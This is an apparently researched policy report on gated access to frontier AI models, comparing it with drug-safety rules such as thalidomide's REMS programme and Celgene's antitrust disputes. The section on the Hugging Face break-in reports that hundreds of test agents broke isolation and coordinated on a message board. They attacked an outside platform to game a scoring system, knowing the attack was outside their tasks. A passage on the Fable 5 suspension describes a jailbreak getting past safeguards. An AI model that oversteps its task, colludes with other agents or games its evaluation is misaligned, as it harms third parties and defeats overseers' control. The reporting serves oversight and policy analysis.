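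How long open-weight models take to match closed ones matters a great deal for gated access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures this delay by matching a new open-weight model to the earlier closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

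Two kinds of test produced that range. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or analysing a program, from beginner to expert level. On these, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The second used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On one of these networks, The Last Ones, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second kind of test less weight because it used only a few networks, and because a model may get stuck by losing track of a long plan rather than for lack of hacking skill.

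Later that month, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, only three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On a harder test of writing exploits for the software inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this work.

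By the end of the year, an open-weight model had caught up with one that Anthropic had restricted. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on three new ranges with stronger defences. In June, Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so access to that level of ability was restricted for about five months.

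Other researchers get somewhat different figures. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index of cybersecurity tests from the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures general ability, where the gap is smaller.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
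| AISI, simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's release to open weights |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

A general score is a poor guide to when a dangerous skill will become public, since cyber ability seems to arrive later. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a science blog post, describes Epoch AI's estimate of a general lag of about four months as one that "uses a generous definition of catching up".

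All these figures compare released models. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the best existing model and the best downloadable one is larger than the gap between released models. The simulated networks also differ from real ones. The Last Ones has no staff fighting back and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that completes it could not necessarily break into a well-defended bank.

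### Biology is harder to measure

AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other abilities, and there is much less evidence on biology. In September 2026 a researcher asked several models a question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis, and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick graded the answers. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, scored 85% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, according to *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). The newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer.

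The result shows that open-weight models can be as useful as a leading closed model for at least some specialist work, and that a filter on the closed model doesn't stop someone who can switch to an open-weight one. But one harmless question and one grader aren't enough to estimate how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Refusals also make comparisons over longer periods misleading. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio combines several tests into an index of biological ability. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that some newer models score lower on this index than older ones from the same family because their developers added safeguards. An open-weight model could therefore appear to catch up with a closed one only because the closed one refused to answer.

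Even a good score would be harder to interpret in biology than in cybersecurity. A model can find a software flaw, write the exploit and run it entirely on a computer, but someone trying to make a pathogen still has to get materials and do laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expects the danger to grow gradually as models help with more of these steps, with no clear point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

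### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors can also shorten the lag by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Decoder reported that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. The accusation alone doesn't show how much of Moonshot's progress came from distillation.

Distillation is hard to stop with an access check because each request can be harmless. A misuse classifier flags dangerous questions, but a company can copy a model's general reasoning by asking thousands of ordinary ones. Identity checks might help more if they let the supplier link many accounts to one buyer.

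Restricting the most dangerous answers may still limit what a copy learns. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 trailed so far behind in cybersecurity. This could happen because the public versions of American models block most cyber requests, so a developer copying them would collect few examples of that work. This is speculative, since Moonshot may have just spent less effort on cyber skills. If this explanation is right, the restrictions delayed the copying, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still reached the level of Mythos 5 a few months later.

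### What a few months are worth

Some observers concluded that restricting access was pointless. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had caught up with gated ones. He took a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

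He was early, since measurements published the following month still showed Kimi K3 trailing the best American models by a wide margin. But he has since been proved right that Anthropic could not keep the abilities of Mythos 5 out of public hands for good.

The better defence of gated access is that it delays attackers, even if the ability eventually spreads. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers have anything comparable. SecureBio credits Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected companies and agencies with giving them time to find and strengthen exposed systems, but also calls this an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company's decision. Anthropic's partners used those months to find flaws on a large scale.

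The benefit of the delay depends on how fast people install repairs. Suppose approved defenders find a flaw in April and an open-weight model that can find it appears in September. An online service that updates its software within a week gets the full benefit. A hospital that needs a year to replace the affected equipment is exposed from September until the following April. It may even be worse off if publishing the repair shows attackers where to look.

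In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier views after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". His best guess was that patching had accelerated and that overstretched response teams were a sign of "the system working". This is plausible, but a surge in disclosures would look much the same at first whether defenders or attackers were winning, so the number of successful attacks would be better evidence.

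Gated access can also give defenders repeated head starts as open-weight models improve, because closed models keep improving too, but defenders have to use each one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models continue to lag closed ones by the same amount of time, they could do the same by mid-2027.

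The argument is weaker for biology. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture, and people have to agree to take it. Five months' notice of a new biological capability would help with some preparations, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders, but it would not be enough time to immunise a population. A longer delay would help much more, but many specialised biological tools already have open weights.

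### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, during an OpenAI test that involved no customers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in an environment meant to be isolated and turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sold.

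METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate had shared a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they looked for ways to get a pass from the automatic scoring system. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that system worked. Agents took part even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

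The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full transcripts, far too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They also missed a small part of the agents' activity. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published version, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions without a note in the text. The exact counts may be a little off, but that doesn't change the main finding that hundreds of agents joined an attack nobody had asked for.

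The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day and announced its role on 21 July. It acknowledged that some earlier signals could have led it to respond faster.

Checking a customer's photo ID, business certificate or purpose would have made no difference, and neither would withholding the main model from sale, because OpenAI was already doing that. Drugs offer no close parallel, because a capsule does nothing until somebody takes it, whereas a model can act as soon as its developer runs it with tools and a network connection. METR reports that these experiments launched tens of thousands of agents.

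The remedies are therefore different from those for a dishonest customer. OpenAI plans to isolate its test environments more tightly, monitor more closely what agents write and do, train further against this behaviour, and respond faster to alarms. It also maintains that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, which would mean that the public had more protection from the models OpenAI sold than from its internal one.

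## Legal authority and penalties

Federal law requires a drug manufacturer to run a safety programme, and the government can fine it if it doesn't. An AI company's trusted-access programme rests mostly on a contract the company writes itself. The US government can still intervene. In June 2026, a government letter led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable public models the same day.

### The rule behind the 1998 approval

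The FDA brought thalidomide back under 21 CFR 314.520, *Approval with restrictions to assure safe use*, which applies when the agency concludes that an effective drug can be used safely only if its distribution or use is restricted. The FDA must then require the restrictions needed for safe use, in proportion to the drug's particular danger. The rule gives two examples, which are limiting supply to facilities or doctors with special training or experience, and requiring specified medical procedures before supply. The pregnancy tests in STEPS were a restriction of the second kind.

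When it issued the rule, the FDA said that the applicant would agree to the restrictions at the time of approval. Celgene could have refused, but then it could not have sold thalidomide. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2017) says that manufacturers set up the early safety programmes voluntarily. That description fits Roche's 1988 programme for isotretinoin better than STEPS, which Celgene had to accept to get approval.

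The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) groups this rule with others on drugs for serious or life-threatening illnesses, including one that sets out the procedure for withdrawing an approval. The threat of withdrawal would have been hard to carry out, because it would have meant not only punishing Celgene but also taking thalidomide from every patient who was following the rules.

### What the 2007 law lets the FDA require

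Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require a REMS before it approves a drug, or afterwards if new safety information emerges, in which case the manufacturer normally has 120 days to propose one. *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (21 U.S.C. 355-1) lists factors for the agency to consider, including how many people are likely to use the drug, how serious their disease is, how much they are expected to benefit and how bad the side effects are.

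The binding conditions, the elements to assure safe use, have a higher threshold. The FDA must determine that it would otherwise have to refuse the drug or withdraw it, and the conditions must address a specific serious risk named on the label. The law allows six kinds:

- training, experience or certification for prescribers
- certification for pharmacies and others who dispense the drug
- dispensing only in certain settings, such as hospitals
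- evidence of safe conditions before dispensing, such as a laboratory result
- monitoring of each patient
- enrolment of each patient in a registry

The same law limits what the FDA can require. The conditions must not be "unduly burdensome on patient access to the drug", and the agency must particularly consider patients who have life-threatening diseases, live in rural areas or have functional limitations. Where practicable, the conditions should match those for drugs with similar risks and work with the systems pharmacies already use. The FDA must publish each condition within 30 days and explain how it will reduce the risk.

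Manufacturers must assess their programmes after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, and they or the FDA can propose changes at any time. After approval, a manufacturer can dispute a particular condition before a board of government scientists and health practitioners. The board excludes FDA staff who reviewed the drug, and its recommendation is public. Manufacturers can't use this process to contest the decision to require a REMS. Doctors and patients can't use it at all, although the law requires the FDA to seek their views on the programme's burden.

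### Who pays for a breach

Fines for breaking a REMS apply to the "responsible person", the company that applied for the drug's approval or holds it. The U.S. Code sets the amounts in the penalty section after *Injunction proceedings*. A company can owe up to $250,000 for each violation, with a limit of $1 million in one proceeding. The fines increase if the violation continues after a written notice. For example, a manufacturer that kept supplying uncertified pharmacies after a notice would owe $250,000 for the first 30 days, $500,000 for the next 30 and $1 million for each 30 days after that, reaching the overall limit of $10 million after about a year.

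Ten million dollars is not much for a company with a successful drug, so the risk of losing the drug's approval probably matters more. The government must give the company written notice, offer a hearing and issue its order on the record. The company then has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

These fines don't apply to a doctor who prescribes without checking a pregnancy test, or to a pharmacist who dispenses without an authorisation. The law relies on the manufacturer to deal with them, and allows it to monitor and improve how pharmacies and other health workers carry out the conditions. A doctor who loses certification can no longer prescribe that drug but can still prescribe everything else. State licensing boards can impose a heavier penalty by suspending a doctor's or pharmacist's right to practise, but they act under state law, and the REMS statute does not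 mention them. The only penalty a patient risks by lying about contraception is losing her supply of the drug.

The size of the possible fines doesn't show how often the FDA imposes them. Doctors can also lose their certification, but the fentanyl manufacturers reported removing none for inappropriate prescribing in five years, even though such prescribing was common. Missing information makes enforcement harder, because the FDA can punish only the breaches it learns about, and much of its information comes from the companies it would fine. In 2013, the health department's inspector general found that manufacturers' REMS assessments often lacked data the FDA had requested.

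### Access by contract

Anthropic and OpenAI write their own admission criteria, which customers accept as part of the terms. Either company can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion, as OpenAI did for some individual users in August.

When a customer breaks the rules, the company can usually do no more than cut off access or sue for breach of contract. An approved user who attacks somebody else's network also commits a crime, whatever tool he used. But American security testers generally don't need a government licence, so there is no equivalent of a state medical board that can bar a careless tester from the profession.

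*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, complains that AI companies set access standards case by case. It asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded from one. Anthropic has since published detailed criteria for its three tiers, which answers part of the complaint. Recourse is still limited, at best, to a new application to the same company.

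Drug law requires manufacturers to give any willing prescriber or pharmacy in a remote area the opportunity to get certified, so a drug company can't exclude small rural pharmacies because certifying them is too much trouble. No similar rule seems to stop an AI company from turning away a small hospital's security team. This comparison does not come from the sources on either field, but the difference affects who gets protected, because AI companies have mostly chosen organisations whose failure would affect very large numbers of people.

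### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by promising not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but it sets up a way for the government to examine powerful models before their release. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes a review period before release and classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers. It calls the framework "voluntary in form" and the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment.

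A participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements.

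RUSI objects more to the secrecy of the threshold than to the government's early access. It contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the AI Office published legal powers to demand information and evaluate general-purpose models.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the executive order, and three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter arrived on 12 June. Lutnick told the company to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

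The letter did not mention American users, but Anthropic cut them off too. ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* explains that a narrower cutoff would have required the company to verify every user's nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. A demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

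According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, another company found the jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The Wall Street Journal report cited in the memo names the company as Amazon, a partial competitor that also sells access to Claude.

If Anthropic described the technique correctly, this was weak evidence for shutting down a product that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Fixing flaws in code is routine work for defenders. But Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, and it had received the government's evidence only verbally. Without a published finding, outsiders can't check whether officials knew of something worse.

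The government relaxed the restrictions in stages, first letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners in late June. By 17 July Fable 5 was back on public sale with extra safeguards that passed more requests to weaker models, according to *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute. Anthropic had negotiated this in private. Sexton complains that the administration never explained its decision or said which changes had made the model safe.

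### What the critics made of it

Sexton of Third Way and Londoño of Cato object to much the same things, although their organizations seldom want the same regulation. Neither could find a public standard that Fable 5 had failed. Sexton asks whether officials would have responded the same way to a GPT-5.5 jailbreak, since the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, but he doesn't show that they would have acted differently. His stronger point is that customers can't trust a clearance that may depend on a company's relationship with the White House.

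Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and predicts retaliation against companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests. He notes that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported White House request. That suggests companies find such requests hard to refuse. The Fable case supports his prediction less well, because Anthropic had not refused. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations. If so, even a company that cooperates can't be sure of keeping its product on sale.

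Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds and follow a known process. The REMS law supports his view. A drug company facing a fine gets written notice and a hearing and can go to court, and the FDA has to explain its access conditions publicly. Anthropic got a letter with no details late on a Friday afternoon. This comparison makes the drug system look slightly better than it is, since an emergency may leave no time for a hearing, but the government could have published its reasons later.

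### Pledges with deadlines

In September the White House took a gentler approach, and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" covering independent audits and internal controls. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would keep a self-regulatory framework.

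The pledges were given deadlines in December. By the end of the year, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor could catch a company that ignores its own rules for admitting users, but only if the audit covers those rules.

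Some federal demands may be mandatory. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that from 9 October the administration required AI companies to report and fix security incidents, with no stated penalty. AiSeek is a news aggregator, so a stronger source would be preferable. Such a reporting duty would resemble Celgene's duty to tell the FDA about exposed pregnancies, but without a penalty, compliance would depend on the companies' goodwill.

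### The bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act came closest to giving the government a formal emergency power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill relies on independent verification organisations, private auditors that AI companies would pay and the government would license. According to Sexton, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could order the company to suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

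Sexton sees two weaknesses. Auditors who depend on fees from AI companies may become rubber stamps, and nobody has to decide before launch whether a model is safe enough to release. The final decision would also stay with the Commerce Secretary, who sent the Fable letter.

By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. Trahan had revised FRONTIER, although Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous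 models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What a developer must do before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Obtain approval for an advanced model |
| SAFE AI, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government safety standards |

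None of the three had become law by 4 December. This Congress ends in early January, and bills not passed by then lapse, so sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce all three. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three but worry about its timetable, under which the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once but most other measures would come only after 18 months.

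### Whether the law requires user checks

These federal proposals regulate models and their developers, while a REMS also governs the people who prescribe, dispense and receive the drug. The published accounts of the three bills, the executive order and the September pledges describe no requirement that companies verify their users' identity or purpose. At the federal level, the checks that Anthropic and OpenAI run therefore appear to be mostly company policy.

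The June directive came closest to a legal requirement to identify users, because Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality to comply without a complete shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls for checking nationality. Sanctions law gives them another reason to know who their customers are, and some state or foreign laws may require more. But nationality is a poor guide to a user's purpose, since a passport check would have excluded a British hospital's security staff and admitted an American criminal.

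### Whether Congress should write the rules

Anthropic itself wants a law, and its June statement accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Sexton says that a company can withdraw from voluntary testing whenever it likes, which nobody would accept for medicines or nuclear power. RUSI argues that companies are easy to pressure when they negotiate separately with the government, and that a shared standard would help them refuse improper demands.

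The main objection to mandatory review is speed. Sexton, who favours it, admits that the FDA can take years over a decision while AI companies release new models every few months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would probably do much of the testing, has a budget of $15 million, and he thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. Londoño worries that an agency that can keep a model off the market can also punish a company the president dislikes. Since models produce speech, the temptation to do so may be greater than with drugs.

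The Fable episode weakens this last objection, because the government used that sort of power without any new statute. A law that required published reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal would at least make abuse easier to see and to challenge in court. This is a good argument for fair procedure, but whether every advanced model should need approval before release depends on how well and how quickly the government can test models.

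A law modelled on REMS would also have to set the terms on which people get access, which the current bills largely leave alone. Sexton addresses part of this by proposing that defenders of critical infrastructure receive new models first. Congress could also require companies to publish their criteria, give reasons for refusals, hear appeals and avoid needless burdens on small defenders. The REMS law already contains versions of several of these duties, though it gives manufacturers, rather than patients, the right to dispute a decision.

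Such a law would do little about open-weight models from abroad, and SAFE's 18-month wait looks long compared with the roughly five months Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match Mythos 5. The delay would matter less for rules about reasons and appeals, because they apply to whichever model a company is restricting at the time.

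## Commercial interests of the companies that control access

Celgene ran thalidomide's safety programme and also earned money from selling the drug. This gave it an incentive both to use the safety rules to keep the drug from competitors and to promote it to more patients than the evidence justified. Celgene paid to settle lawsuits accusing it of both. Anthropic and OpenAI also control access to products they sell, so they may face the same incentives.

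### Why a generic maker needs the original drug

A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that its version contains the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug and that the body absorbs it in much the same way, but it doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials. For the comparison it needs a small supply of the brand-name drug, which it normally buys from a wholesaler. Under STEPS no wholesaler could sell it thalidomide, so Celgene was the only possible supplier.

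The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, warned a court in 2014 that a brand company in this position can block a competitor just by refusing to sell. A lot of money is at stake, because by the commission's figures the first generic usually costs 20–30% less than the brand, and the discount can reach 85% or more once several generics are on sale.

The 2007 law that created REMS forbids a manufacturer to use the programme to "block or delay approval" of a generic. The FDA also told Celgene in a letter that it did not intend the thalidomide restrictions to keep generic makers from getting the drug for testing. But neither the law nor the letter set a deadline for Celgene to supply any capsules.

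### Mylan's ten years of requests

The generic manufacturer Mylan started work on thalidomide in September 2003. In *Mylan Pharmaceuticals v. Celgene Corporation*, federal judge Salas (2014) summarized Mylan's allegations about what happened next, which she had to assume were true at that stage of the case.

Mylan first asked Celgene for thalidomide samples through an intermediary in October 2004. Celgene replied in June 2005 that it did not deal with intermediaries. When Mylan asked directly, Celgene said it would need the FDA's agreement. That came in September 2007, when the FDA called Mylan's study plans "acceptable". Celgene then wrote that its concerns were "independent of FDA's regulatory oversight" and asked for ten categories of information, including Mylan's record of compliance and its insurance. Mylan supplied the information and agreed to cover Celgene's liability. Celgene asked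 further questions in October 2008 and June 2009, and Mylan gave up on thalidomide.

Mylan says the same thing happened with lenalidomide. It spent almost three years seeking samples before taking its safety plans to the FDA, which found them adequate in July 2013. In March 2014 Mylan sent Celgene a signed agreement to cover any liability, and Celgene replied with eight more categories of questions.

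Mylan sued within weeks. *Another REMS Antitrust Lawsuit* (Karst, 2014) quotes Mylan's central allegation, that Celgene "used REMS as a pretext". Mylan asked the court to make Celgene sell the samples at market price and pay for the sales Mylan had lost. Another generic maker, Lannett, had sued Celgene over thalidomide in 2008 and settled.

Celgene (2017) told a House subcommittee that it consistently offered to sell samples, subject to safety conditions, and that it could face lawsuits and damage to its reputation if a generic maker mishandled them. It said that some generic makers had poor compliance records and some had never worked with such dangerous drugs. Celgene also reported no birth defects in over a million prescription cycles of thalidomide and two related drugs.

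Celgene's worries were reasonable, because a comparison study may give a teratogen to healthy volunteers, who get no medical benefit from it. But by 2009 the FDA had accepted Mylan's plans for thalidomide and Mylan had promised to cover the liability, which left much less to worry about. Each further month of questions also protected Celgene's sales. Its motive was hard to prove because it could have sent the same letters out of real concern or to keep out a competitor.

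### How the Mylan case ended

American companies can usually choose whom they do business with, including competitors. Celgene argued that the main exception to this rule did not apply because it had never supplied Mylan. Salas did not think earlier dealings were essential, and she noted that Celgene had done business with other generic companies and research organisations. She let the monopoly claim go ahead.

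She later indicated that Celgene could probably be liable for what it did after Mylan's testing plans were approved, but not before, according to Law360's *Mylan Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Celgene Corporation*. That line is sensible because, once the plans were approved, a body with no sales at stake had answered the safety question. In 2018 she refused to decide the case without a trial, finding the facts still in dispute, according to Saiber (2018), a law firm that represented Mylan.

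Fierce Pharma's *Wiping its slate ahead of BMS buy, Celgene to pay $117M* reports that Celgene paid Mylan $62 million to settle the case before a trial due to start in October 2019. At 2016 sales rates, lenalidomide alone brought in that much in about three days. The settlement left open whether Celgene's safety concerns were a pretext. Celgene also agreed to pay $55 million to end a related class action but then backed out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Celgene backs out of $55M drug monopoly settlement*.

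The FDA approved Natco's generic thalidomide in April 2023, almost 20 years after Mylan began work on one. The missing samples can't explain all of that delay, because Celgene also held thalidomide patents that ran until 2023.

### Patents on the safety programme

Some of Celgene's patents covered the safety programme itself. Prost describes two of them in *Celgene Corporation v. Peter*. The first claimed the core of the original programme, from registering everyone in a computer system to authorising a sale only after a pregnancy check. The second covered a revised version of STEPS that also sorted patients into risk groups and issued an approval code.

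A generic maker also needs a safety programme, and the law normally requires it to share one with the brand-name company. The FDA can waive this requirement if the brand-name company has patented part of the programme and the generic maker can't get a licence, but a separate programme with the same steps might still infringe the patent. A brand-name company that sues promptly over a patent also gets an automatic 30-month delay in the generic's approval, so even a weak patent can be worth having. Patents on safety measures may therefore discourage other manufacturers from copying good precautions.

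Akin Gump's *Celgene Fights Back Against PTAB’s Determination of Unpatentability of Cancer-Related Patent Claims* (2016) identifies the challenger to Celgene's patents as Kyle Bass, a hedge fund manager who filed almost three dozen petitions against patents in 2015. The patent office's review board ruled in October 2016 that Celgene's methods were obvious. Earlier publications had described a pregnancy-prevention programme for isotretinoin and a registry for clozapine, the two schemes that STEPS drew on. Only one of the 42 claims in the two patents survived, and a federal appeals court upheld the board's decisions in 2019.

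By then the ruling had little practical value. The patents expired in August 2018 and October 2020, according to a complaint by the health insurer Centene (2026). Centene is suing Celgene, its present owner Bristol Myers Squibb and several generic makers over lenalidomide, alleging that Celgene shared its profits with generic makers that agreed to enter the market late and limit their sales. If Centene is right, the safety programme was only one of several ways Celgene held off competition.

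### The CREATES Act

Congress dealt with the sample problem in December 2019 by passing the CREATES Act. U.S. Code's *Title 21* lays out the procedure for a drug with a strict REMS:

1. The generic maker asks the FDA for authorisation to obtain the drug. If people will take it in a trial, the company must offer protections comparable to those of the REMS. The FDA has 120 days to issue the authorisation.
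2. The manufacturer then has 31 days from receiving the request and the authorisation to deliver the samples. It may charge no more than the wholesale price and may add no conditions.
3. If it fails to deliver, the generic maker can sue. The court can order the sale and award legal costs. If the manufacturer had no legitimate business reason for the delay, the court also adds a sum large enough to deter it from doing the same again.

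That sum can be as high as the manufacturer's entire revenue from the drug during the delay. At lenalidomide's 2016 sales, the limit would have risen by about $580 million a month, roughly nine times Mylan's $62 million.

Celgene had opposed an earlier version of the bill, arguing that "comparable" protections might be weaker than the REMS, that the FDA would not have to check them properly, and that companies would sue instead of negotiating. The first two objections have some merit. But the final law also protects the manufacturer from liability if a generic maker handles the samples carelessly, which removes the best reason for the years of letters about insurance.

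The law appears to work. Pink Sheet's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* counts 60 authorisations issued and only two refused. It also reports that in the first lawsuit under the act, Teva sought samples of a drug for a rare inherited disorder and dropped the case once the manufacturer, Amicus, agreed to supply them. However, an authorisation does not mean that a generic has reached the market, and outsiders can see less than before. FDA's *Access to Product Samples* explains that the agency took down its public list of the drugs for which generic makers had sought its help, since the act now gave them another remedy.

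### Selling to more patients

Celgene's sales were growing fast while it questioned whether Mylan was fit to handle a few capsules. Much of the early growth in thalidomide sales came from off-label prescribing. Doctors may legally prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, but its manufacturer may not promote it for those uses.

Beverly Brown, a former Celgene sales manager, sued the company over its promotion of thalidomide and lenalidomide. She sued on the government's behalf under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of any money recovered. According to the Justice Department's *Celgene Agrees to Pay $280 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, she alleged that Celgene made misleading statements about the drugs, paid kickbacks to doctors who prescribed them, and caused false claims to be submitted to public health insurance programs. In July 2017 Celgene agreed to pay $280 million, of which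 $259.3 million went to the federal government and the rest to 28 states and the District of Columbia.

Celgene did not admit liability. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the company denied wrongdoing and said it had settled to avoid uncertainty. Bloomberg's *Celgene Settles Whistle-Blower Fraud Suit for $280 Million* reported that the payment equaled about two weeks of lenalidomide sales.

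The safety programme would not have stopped this kind of promotion, because it checked for pregnancy, not whether the drug was likely to help. The settled claims include no allegation that Celgene skipped pregnancy tests to sell more capsules. Celgene had a strong commercial reason not to, since one well-publicised birth defect could have forced the drug off the market. Its interests matched the public's on preventing birth defects, the danger everybody was watching, but not on questions that attracted less attention, such as whether a given cancer patient should be taking thalidomide at all.

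### Who received Claude Mythos Preview first

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview, who numbered roughly 50, according to CyberScoop. Besides the companies named earlier, Anthropic lists Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks among the launch partners.

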